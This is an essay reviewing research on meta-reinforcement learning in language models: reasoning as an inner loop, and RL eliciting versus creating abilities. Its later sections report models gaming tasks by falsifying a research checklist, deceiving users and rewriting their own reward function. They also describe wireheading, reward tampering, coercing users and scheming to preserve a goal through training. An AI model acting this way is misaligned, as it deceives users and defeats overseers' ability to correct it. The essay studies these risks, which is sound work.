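Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Markovian* that the best policy for a finite set of training problems can memorise the answers, a problem that also affected the small transformers. When they ran GRPO with a limit of 32 tokens per response, the model learned to skip the reasoning and state the answer. Its training accuracy matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. Ordinary RL therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to reconsider.

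Their method, BARL, trains the model as if the right answer were uncertain, even though the trainer knows it. This applies the Bayes-adaptive objective to candidate answers. For each problem, the model writes five traces. Their final answers and the true one make up a set of hypotheses, and under hypothesis $i$ the answer $y_i$ earns the reward. The value of a reasoning step is then

$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t,a_t)\;\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)\;\prod_{t'<t} e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'} - r_i(s_{t'},a_{t'})|}$$

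with the weights scaled to add up to 1. $Q_i$ is the step's value if $y_i$ is right, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model would answer $y_i$ if it stopped now. The last factor lowers the weight of hypotheses that have predicted badly. The observed reward $r_{t'}$ is how much an earlier step raised the model's probability of the true answer, and $r_i$ is the same quantity for $y_i$. If a step raised the first by 0.3 and lowered the second by 0.2, then with $\beta = 1$ the weight of $y_i$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. RL reinforces each step of 128 tokens according to this value, so a step towards a plausible answer can earn credit even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

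In a toy task that illustrates the intended effect, a small transformer can output 0, 1 or 2 and has to produce the prompt's digit three times in a row within 29 steps. It trains on prompts 0 and 1 and is tested on 2. With ordinary RL, the network memorised the two training solutions and failed on the new prompt. With the BARL objective, it learned to try a new triplet after one failed, which also worked on the new prompt.

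On four mathematics benchmarks, BARL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.6% to 60.3%, compared with 58.4% for GRPO and 59.6% for a variant of the MRT bonus that takes less computation. Its lead over GRPO was 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter distilled model. BARL also needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO. The untrained model wrote more remarks about reconsidering than the trained model but got fewer answers right, so many of those remarks were probably a matter of style.

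### Learning or computation

The main objection is that a trace without outside feedback brings in no new information about the task. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove a general version of this in a paper about tutoring. A student gives −4 as the value of $(-2)^2$. The student may have computed $-(2^2)$, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If $Z$ is the student's mistake, $X$ the problem, $Y$ the answer and $C$ a trace that the model writes from $X$ and $Y$ alone, then

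$$I(Z; C \mid X, Y) = 0$$

which means that the trace adds no information about the mistake, however long it is. Asking the student for $(-3)^2$ would help, because the two mistakes lead to −9 and −6.

A mathematics problem has no hidden fact of this kind, since its statement already determines the answer. *Count Counts* (2025) adds that the model knows exactly how its environment will respond, because each token is added to the text. On this view, producing a reasoning trace is like doing long division, and "learning" is the wrong word for it. The model also checks its work with the same weights that produced its mistakes. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) summarises work by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to correct themselves without external feedback.

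This objection applies to BARL's theory. Zhang and colleagues use a tree of possible answers to prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a fixed one. With four equally likely answers, the fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time and the adaptive one always does. But the adaptive policy sees a reward of zero whenever it reaches a wrong answer. In the toy task, too, the network can tell that a triplet was wrong because the episode continues. A trained model gets no such signal when it works on a new mathematics problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the model to estimate the reward from the text.

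But a model can be uncertain about the result of its own computation, and can treat this uncertainty like any other. Decision theorists worked this out well before language models. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations, which carry a penalty and don't affect the outside world. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to bring to the final decision, minus the penalty, and the agent stops when no computation is worth doing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to reasoning traces. In the three-method example, switching is worth a great deal after method 1 is rejected, because it raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.92. If method 1 passes, trying another method is worth nothing.

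The two sides disagree partly because they measure information differently. Setlur and colleagues, in the essay that set out the meta-RL picture, expect the tokens of a trace to carry more and more information about the right answer, even without tools. This can be true for a model that cannot compute everything its input implies, but not for an ideal reasoner, who could deduce the answer from the problem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning creates no information if computation is unlimited, but makes hidden knowledge accessible when computation is limited.

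On questions that the model could in principle work out, a reasoning trace can change the model's beliefs and later choices while the weights stay fixed, which is enough to call the trace an inner loop. The trace cannot reveal a fact that the input leaves open, such as which mistake a student made.

Tools can give a model better checks and new information. A calculator can do only the first, because the problem already determines its output. With a perfect check, accuracy in the three-method example would be 1. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves that a verbal judgement which sometimes errs carries less information than a full verdict, and recommends running the code first where possible. A file, a search result or a user's reply can contain facts that the prompt did not, and then the zero-information result no longer applies. *ECHO* (2026) contrasts BARL's beliefs, which concern hypotheses inside a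 trace, with those of an ECHO agent, which updates its beliefs about an outside variable from real observations. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by having a search agent write a reflection after each complete search and use it in the next.

Reasoning also helps when a model receives new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models the results of a series of experiments and compared their beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer. The models came much closer to that answer with reasoning switched on.

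### Reasoning about how an answer will be scored

In the meta-RL picture, the unknown in a problem is its reward function, so every trace is formally an attempt to find out what earns reward. This makes little difference for a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, because finding the answer the grader accepts takes the same steps as finding the correct answer.

The picture makes more definite predictions when similar requests have different graders, as in the sales-data example. Thinking about the grader is useful only when it could change what the model hands in, and the same is true of searching the files for signs of the grader. The model can estimate the 70 to 30 odds from its experience of training, but further thinking alone should not help it work out which grader it faces. Longer traces should therefore improve its solutions more than its guesses about the grader, unless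 it has tools to look for evidence.

The picture does not predict how much of this reasoning will appear in writing. A model can follow a fixed habit that suits its usual graders without mentioning them, and a model that often mentions graders may be repeating a phrase, as the untrained model did when it reconsidered often with little effect. The picture also does not predict which check training will produce. The model could learn to check whether the answer is true, whether the user would be satisfied, or whether the grader would accept it. All three checks give nearly the same verdicts when the answer key is correct, so the benchmark gains of MRT and BARL cannot show which one a model has learned.

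## Whether agentic training builds a new learner or reweights an old one

On the new-learner account, RL creates an adaptive algorithm that the pretrained model lacked, as RL-squared does when it starts from random weights. On the reweighting account, pretraining on text already gave the model in-context learning, and RL makes some of its existing behaviours more frequent. In the BARL experiments, the language model wrote remarks about reconsidering its answer before RL began, so some of what looks like learned adaptation in a trained model may predate RL.

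### The reweighting formula

The reweighting account has an exact form when the trainer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of writing response $y$, $q$ is the trained model's, and $R$ is the reward. The KL term measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best $q$ is

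$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities to add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $R$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The KL term is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other $q$ does better.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. Training then multiplies the weight of every right answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, its success rate rises to 60%, while a base rate of 0.01% rises to only 1.5%. Any two right answers keep their relative frequency because their weights are multiplied by the same factor.

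The formula is an idealisation. Many training runs use no penalty, and a network shares its weights across prompts, so practice on one problem changes its behaviour on others. Taken literally, the formula would also count any training as reweighting, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability and an RL-squared network with random weights gives some probability to every sequence of actions. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a realistic number of samples. Training elicits an ability when it makes behaviour the model could already produce within that limit more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within the limit.

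### What would tell the accounts apart

If RL only reweights behaviours the base model already has, sampling the base model many times should sometimes produce the trained model's behaviour. To test this for learning, each sample should be a whole trial in which the base model sees its earlier attempts and their results. If the base model sometimes uses a failed attempt to do better on a later one, it already has the inner loop, even if that loop rarely runs.

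Researchers can also test whether adaptation transfers to unfamiliar tasks. Transfer would distinguish a general learner from a collection of local skills, but a learner inherited from the base model would also transfer, so the test needs the base model as a comparison. ORBIT's gains on unfamiliar games after only 100 weight updates are easier to explain if RL strengthened an ability the model already had.

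Finally, researchers can look inside the network. If training reweighted an old learner, the trained model should use the base model's mechanisms and differ mainly in when it uses them. A new learner should have mechanisms with no counterpart in the base model.

### Sampling the base model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the sampling test on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts their base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

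A model can reach a right answer by a bad argument, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had a valid solution for 24 of the 25 rarely solved problems it got right, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation from a stronger model could extend that limit.

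Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that guessing explains much of the catching up. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning and counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, the RL-trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on easier problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

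Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its chance of solving it within 256 tries (pass@256) is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which hurts its performance on other problems. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Ordinary RL made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

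Their method, BBG, concentrates updates on problems that the model has not solved in any of its eight training attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version of a 7-billion-weight model solved at least once.

| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
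| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

BBG's lead over the base model at 256 attempts is only three of the AIME test's 30 problems. Still, the comparison shows that pass@256 can fall even when training produces real gains.

Longer training might also change the result. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that RL first reinforces good moves the model already makes often, which narrows its range, and that rarer, better moves become more likely once the common ones are nearly certain. They cite the ProRL experiments, in which prolonged training reached new solutions. But longer training isn't enough by itself. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

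All of these studies score answers separately, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a model learns across attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL could go further through interaction with an environment over many turns, which agentic RL provides.

### Combining old skills

RL can also build new skills out of ones the base model already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill as the ability to work out what a function does to a string of letters. A model that already knew two such functions learned through RL to apply one after the other, although it had not seen them combined. It could then handle chains of more than two functions, and the ability carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model knew. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*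 (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found similar transfer in Countdown, where RL-trained models solved larger puzzles and used solution forms absent from training.

Other experiments had less success with such combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often brought models above 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills, but they rarely solved problems that needed two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended models' ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples.

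Differences in how likely models are to produce a complete solution before RL probably explain much of this disagreement. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models could perform every step reliably and still gain nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for the trainer to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for RL to start improving them.

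Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, got rough figures for this by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 updates. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. A behaviour with a 3.5% probability appears in about a quarter of groups of eight attempts, and one with a 0.5% probability in about 4%.

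The limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. Clay and colleagues found that RL could teach behaviour with a negligible starting probability when the reward gave accurate partial credit. Agentic training often scores work against a list of criteria, which can give partial credit, so it may build more new behaviour than the all-or-nothing experiments suggest.

### Watching a new procedure form

The clearest case of training building something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was right. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed.

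The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" into "a" in one step. Early in training, it mostly got more reliable at applying single rules. Merged rules started to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single rules by about update 12,500, and the model increasingly reused the merged rules it had already found.

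GRPO favoured valid shortcuts because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a false rule appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures, the bracket is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so training discourages the rule. Fine-tuning on only the successful attempts would train the model to copy it. In the experiment, such fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains levelled off and the model ended up with many more false rules.

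The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved the longer problems even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid merged step. It also used a merged step that training had never required on seven of the nine circuits where that step was possible.

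Pretraining still determined what RL could build. When the small transformer's pretraining data contained simplifying steps in isolation instead of in sequences, RL did not reliably produce merged rules. A control with the same overall share of simplifying steps, but fewer in a row, did no better. RL assembled new procedures from pieces that pretraining had supplied in a usable order. Neither reweighting whole solutions nor creating a learner from nothing can explain these results.

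### Comparing the insides of base and trained models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model they could rebuild from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that induces that behaviour when added. The base model then generated the text, while they used signals from the reasoning model to choose which direction to add and when.

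For models trained by RL alone, this hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models' scores on mathematics tests, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. If the base model had scored 40% and the trained one 80%, the hybrid would have scored about 70%. For distilled models, the hybrid recovered about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

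The result supports reweighting, but the hybrid relies on the reasoning model throughout to find where the two models disagree. That timing may contain much of what the reasoning model learned through RL. Deciding when to check and when to switch is also a large part of what an adaptive algorithm does. The remaining quarter of the gap could come from new mechanisms or from imperfect steering.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 and added it to the activations of a reasoning model built from that base. This made the reasoning model go back and reconsider, but adding the same direction to the base model did not have that effect. The base model therefore already had the representation, and later training connected it to the behaviour. That training was distillation, so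 the finding does not show that RL makes such connections.

Better scores need not come from better strategy. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked the internal features of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during RL on tic-tac-toe. Performance rose dramatically, but the features suggested that the models were making better use of information in the prompt, with no sign of higher-level strategic reasoning.

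Real agentic training often mixes methods. QwQ-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations and RL, recovered about 20% in the hybrid test, much closer to the distilled models. NVIDIA finished training Nemotron 3 Ultra by transferring skills from specialised teacher models. A released agent may therefore have new mechanisms even if its RL stage mostly reused old ones.

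### Learning to game a task from feedback

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of an inner loop released models had without any training across repeated attempts. Four OpenAI models attempted tasks in which a dishonest solution earned the high score. In one, the model had to edit a checklist to make it look as if it had completed research tasks it had not done. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward and a request to reflect on how to do better, then tried again with all of this still in its context.

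GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it did so in 2% of trials with reflection. The first result puts the single-attempt rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent tries would succeed in no more than about 0.3% of trials. The feedback therefore did more than provide extra chances. The other models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%, and more capable models needed fewer rounds of reflection. Those rates come from small samples, with only 32 trials for each of the two o1 models.

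In one transcript, a version of GPT-4o mini already trained on two easier tasks of this kind first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After one reflection, it planned to deceive the user and did so.

This is in-context RL aimed at the reward itself, in models that had not been trained on a sequence of such tasks. It fits the reweighting account, since an inherited ability to use feedback is enough to produce it. It doesn't show that the models wanted the reward, because their instructions were to improve a low score and they could do that only by gaming the task. McKee-Reid and colleagues also note that the model sometimes tried to help by completing the remaining checklist tasks, although the prompt stated that it was too late.

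The second half of the experiment shows how the inner loop can supply training data for the outer one. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at four tasks of this kind, then tested it on a fifth, where it could rewrite its own reward function. The model did this rarely, in two of three runs, when the training attempts came from trials with reflection, and never when they came from single attempts.

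These runs were small, and every training example involved gaming, which would be unrealistic in a commercial run. But the mechanism is general. Reflection can make behaviour that is too rare for training to find common enough to reinforce. An estimate of what RL could amplify is therefore too low if it is based on single attempts by the base model.

### What each account implies for motives

None of these experiments measured motives, so any conclusions about them rest on argument. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, and in doing so has learned their concepts of users, rules, tests and cheating. On the reweighting account, the model's motives after agentic training should resemble those of some character the base model could already play.

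Under this formula, training might change the mix of characters only a little. Suppose the base model works like a careful engineer in 70% of its attempts, with a pass rate of 60%, and like a hasty one in the rest, with a pass rate of 30%. With $\beta = 0.2$, training raises the overall pass rate from 51% to about 99%, but the careful engineer's share rises only from 70% to 82%, because training also keeps the hasty engineer's successes. A large gain in performance can therefore leave character mostly as it was. But with a weak penalty and many tasks that share the same weights, a small advantage for one character could add up to a much larger shift in the mix.

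The motives a model inherits from pretraining may not be good, since the text also describes students who study only for the exam and employees who work only to meet targets. How far reweighting can make such motives dominant depends partly on how likely the model was to act on them before RL.

A learner built by RL has no such stock of characters. The bandit networks, for example, had no concept of a user who might prefer one outcome to another. If agentic training built a learner like that inside a language model, studying the base model would reveal little about the learner's aims, because they would depend on which signals had predicted reward in training.

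The circuit and composition experiments suggest a mixture, in which new procedures use old concepts, at least for models of up to 32 billion weights. Such a model could keep its inherited idea of what a user wants and still acquire habits that bypass it. The rewriting model learned to skip the intermediate steps it had once written out. An agent that learned to do the same might also skip the step of considering whether a shortcut is acceptable.

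## What a learned learner is pursuing

A network can adapt to reward without wanting it. In the mazes that Duan and colleagues used, reaching the target earned a reward of 1, each step cost 0.04, and hitting a wall cost 0.001. On average, the trained network reached the target in fewer steps in its second episode. Three accounts of the network fit this result:

- It seeks the reward signal. The network predicts the number that will arrive at its input and picks actions that should raise it.
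- It seeks the outcome that the reward indicates. The network aims to reach the target and uses the reward as evidence of where the target is.
- It applies learned responses and represents no goal. For example, its weights might make it repeat whatever turns came before a reward.

### A test that separates the accounts

A smaller maze has two rooms and a coin in one of them. The coin stays in the same room for a trial of three episodes, and the network can enter one room per episode. Its observations show whether it has picked up the coin, and its next input also contains the reward, which is 1 if it has and 0 if not. The best policy is to try a room, go back if the coin was there, and otherwise switch. This earns 3 in half of the trials and 2 in the rest, or 2.5 on average.

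Any of the three kinds of network can follow this policy exactly and would then earn 2.5, so the score doesn't lead the outer loop to favor one kind.

An experimenter can tell them apart by freezing the weights and making the reward input contradict the real outcome. Suppose the coin is in the left room, but the input reads 0 there and 1 in the empty right room. After visiting both rooms, a signal-seeker should go right and a coin-seeker should go left. A network with only learned responses could do either, depending on whether training tied its responses to the number or to the coin.

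Two more tests are therefore needed. In both, the rooms are empty, and the instructions explain what a new device in the corridor does. In the first, the device is a switch that sets the reward input to 1 without giving a coin. In the second, it is a machine that gives a coin but leaves the reward input at 0.

| What drives the network | Contradictory rooms | Switch | Coin machine |
|---|---|---|---|
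| Expected reward input | Right | Uses it | Ignores it |
| Expected coin | Left | Ignores it | Uses it |
| Learned response to the input | Right | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Learned response to the coin | Left | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The device tests only work on a network that can understand the instructions, because a network that ignores both devices may have failed to understand them. This rules out the small networks of 2016 but not a language model. In a plain bandit, even the contradictory-room test is impossible, because the payout reaches the network only as a reward input.

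In the simulation of the dopamine experiments, the network's choices followed an altered input signal. This simulation resembled the first test, and all three accounts can explain its result.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect signal-seeking. An agent that must infer what its reward stands for may conclude that it stands only for the signal itself, and no observation can prove this wrong. In the left room, the hypothesis "reward means coins" wrongly predicts a 1, while "reward means whatever number arrives" fits the 0. An agent that reached this conclusion would have an incentive to interfere with the source of its reward, a behavior researchers call wireheading.

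This argument assumes that the agent is still learning what to aim at. If training has already fixed coins as the goal, the network could treat the 0 as a faulty reading.

### Objectives that training does not choose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. When training produces a network that is an optimiser, the network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. The paper names RL-squared and DeepMind's 2016 networks as the research that had come closest to producing such systems.

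One of their examples is an agent that earns reward when a lamp lights up. In training, the only way to light the lamp is to press a button, and the light comes on ten seconds later. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons behave identically. An agent could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects agents by what they do, so this information need not shape their objective.

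Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied training favours networks that search. Suppose training can supply a total of $P$ units of optimisation, spread over $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. A network that does $x$ units of search for itself takes $f(x)$ units of training to build. The optimisation applied to each situation is then

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The network's own search applies in full to every situation, while training has to divide its effort among them. As an illustration, suppose training has $P = 10{,}000$ units of optimisation for $N$ kinds of situation, and must use $f(x) = x^2$ of them to give the network a search that contributes $x$ units to each kind. With $N = 10$, the best $x$ is 5, and the search provides about 0.5% of the optimisation applied to each kind. With $N = 150$, the best $x$ is 75, and the search provides 72%. Real tasks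 share many skills, so $N$ is smaller than a count of tasks suggests. This model does not describe what the network searches for.

Hubinger and colleagues expect complex training environments to favour agents that pursue stand-ins for the scored objective. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring directly about pain avoids that calculation. A coding agent might similarly come to aim at passing tests without working out each time how passing tests leads to a high score.

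Signal-seeking is easier to learn in RL-squared, where the reward is one of the network's inputs. In most agentic RL the model never receives its score, so it would have to infer the score in order to pursue it.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments with the platform game CoinRun show that it can be ambiguous which outcome a reward indicates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, they still avoided obstacles competently, but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. Training on levels with randomly placed coins made this less likely.

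*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that a little variety in coin placement can be enough to teach agents to find coins anywhere in a level. Agents learned to do this when the coins in training were spread over the last 20% of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline got it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava better rather than from seeking the coin. A second agent, using a method called ACE, kept learning in the new levels without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

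The experiments show that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. But these agents were not meta-RL systems, and they may not have had goals, since "keep running right" could be a learned response.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that RL agents generally do not optimise reward. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The maze network faced a similar choice in the tests with the switch and the coin machine.

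His main argument is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens computations that are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers that the button produces reward, its training has not taught it to value that. It may also foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to press buttons instead of tidying, and so not press it.

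Turner argues, against a common view, that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly want other things.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's argument, notes that Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A chess program that searches for winning moves clearly optimises its objective. Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, as the outer loops of RL-squared and GRPO do.

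But a policy-gradient outer loop can produce a different type of inner algorithm, as it did in the two-step task. If that inner algorithm ranked plans by the reward input it expected, it would seek the reward signal even though the algorithm that trained it does not plan. Turner's argument that thoughts of reward are absent during training is also weaker for RL-squared. A bandit network has to compute with its reward input to do well, so training strengthens those computations from the start. The network could still use the reward only as evidence about the arms.

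Turner now considers reward-seeking in language models more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it spontaneously. He had assumed that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal, but pretraining teaches a model the concept before RL begins.

### Planning and tampering

In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Steven Byrnes separated the question of whether an AI plans ahead from the question of whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as part of the world that it can act on. Discussions of reward-seeking often merge the two. Byrnes's example is an AI that is meant to make its user healthier and earns reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

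| | Treats grading as fixed | Treats grading as something to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Works out how to force the user to exercise all day | Works out how to take over the computer that calculates its reward and set the reward to the maximum |
| Does not plan ahead | Occasionally pressures the user by chance, and training strengthens this until it becomes coercion | Occasionally alters its reward by chance, and training strengthens this until it does so reliably |

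Byrnes was responding to the essay, which drew a single distinction between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to optimise for it. Byrnes thought this conflated the two questions. Under the essay's definition, an AI could be a reward-seeker and still behave exactly as its developers intended.

Given Byrnes's distinction, tampering doesn't prove that an agent planned to raise its score. An agent that edits its grader's files may be repeating an accident that training rewarded. Conversely, an agent that plans carefully for a high score may never consider changing the grader. In the classic RL-squared tasks, no action could change how the trainer calculated the reward, so training could not have taught the networks to tamper. A coding agent that can edit its test files has more opportunity to tamper.

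### How far ahead the learner looks

The meta-RL model makes a more definite prediction about time. In RL-squared, the trainer clears the network's memory between trials and adds up reward only within a trial. The simplest policy-gradient update is

$$\sum_i G_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward of trial $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ and $h_{i,t}$ are the actions and histories in that trial. Suppose an action lowers the reward of its own trial by $c$ and raises the reward of the next trial by $b$. Only the loss of $c$ affects the credit for that action. The gain of $b$ goes to the actions of the next trial, so the update discourages the investment however large $b$ is.

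RL-squared also removes the opportunity to give up reward in one trial for more in a later one, because each trial starts with a new task. Within a trial, early exploration can increase reward in later episodes, so the model predicts a learner that pursues reward across episodes but not beyond the end of the trial.

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from what he calls the incentivized episode, the period over which training directly penalises a model for failing to optimise. The incentivized episode is the whole trial in RL-squared and a single attempt in most agentic RL.

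Researchers can't always tell this period from the design. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested it with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A policy-gradient learner that counted only immediate reward almost always learned to defect, as the derivation predicts.

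Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained the agent on its reward summed over a number of steps. With this loop, cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step. Another outer loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst 20% of a population of agents with copies of the best 20%, also produced cooperation. Agents trained with Q-learning, which also ignored future reward, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop. So the boundary holds for simple policy gradients, but other training methods can cross it by accident.

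### What a schemer would need

A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the current run. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent has five runs, and the first two are training. If it goes to B in training, the update changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three. Deception helps the agent only because it cares about later runs. An agent that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would change its goal.

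The meta-RL model doesn't imply such a goal, but it doesn't rule one out. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes, which could learn to want coins within the episode or over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, particularly if the model has no chance to trade coins now for coins later. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens a trillion years from now.

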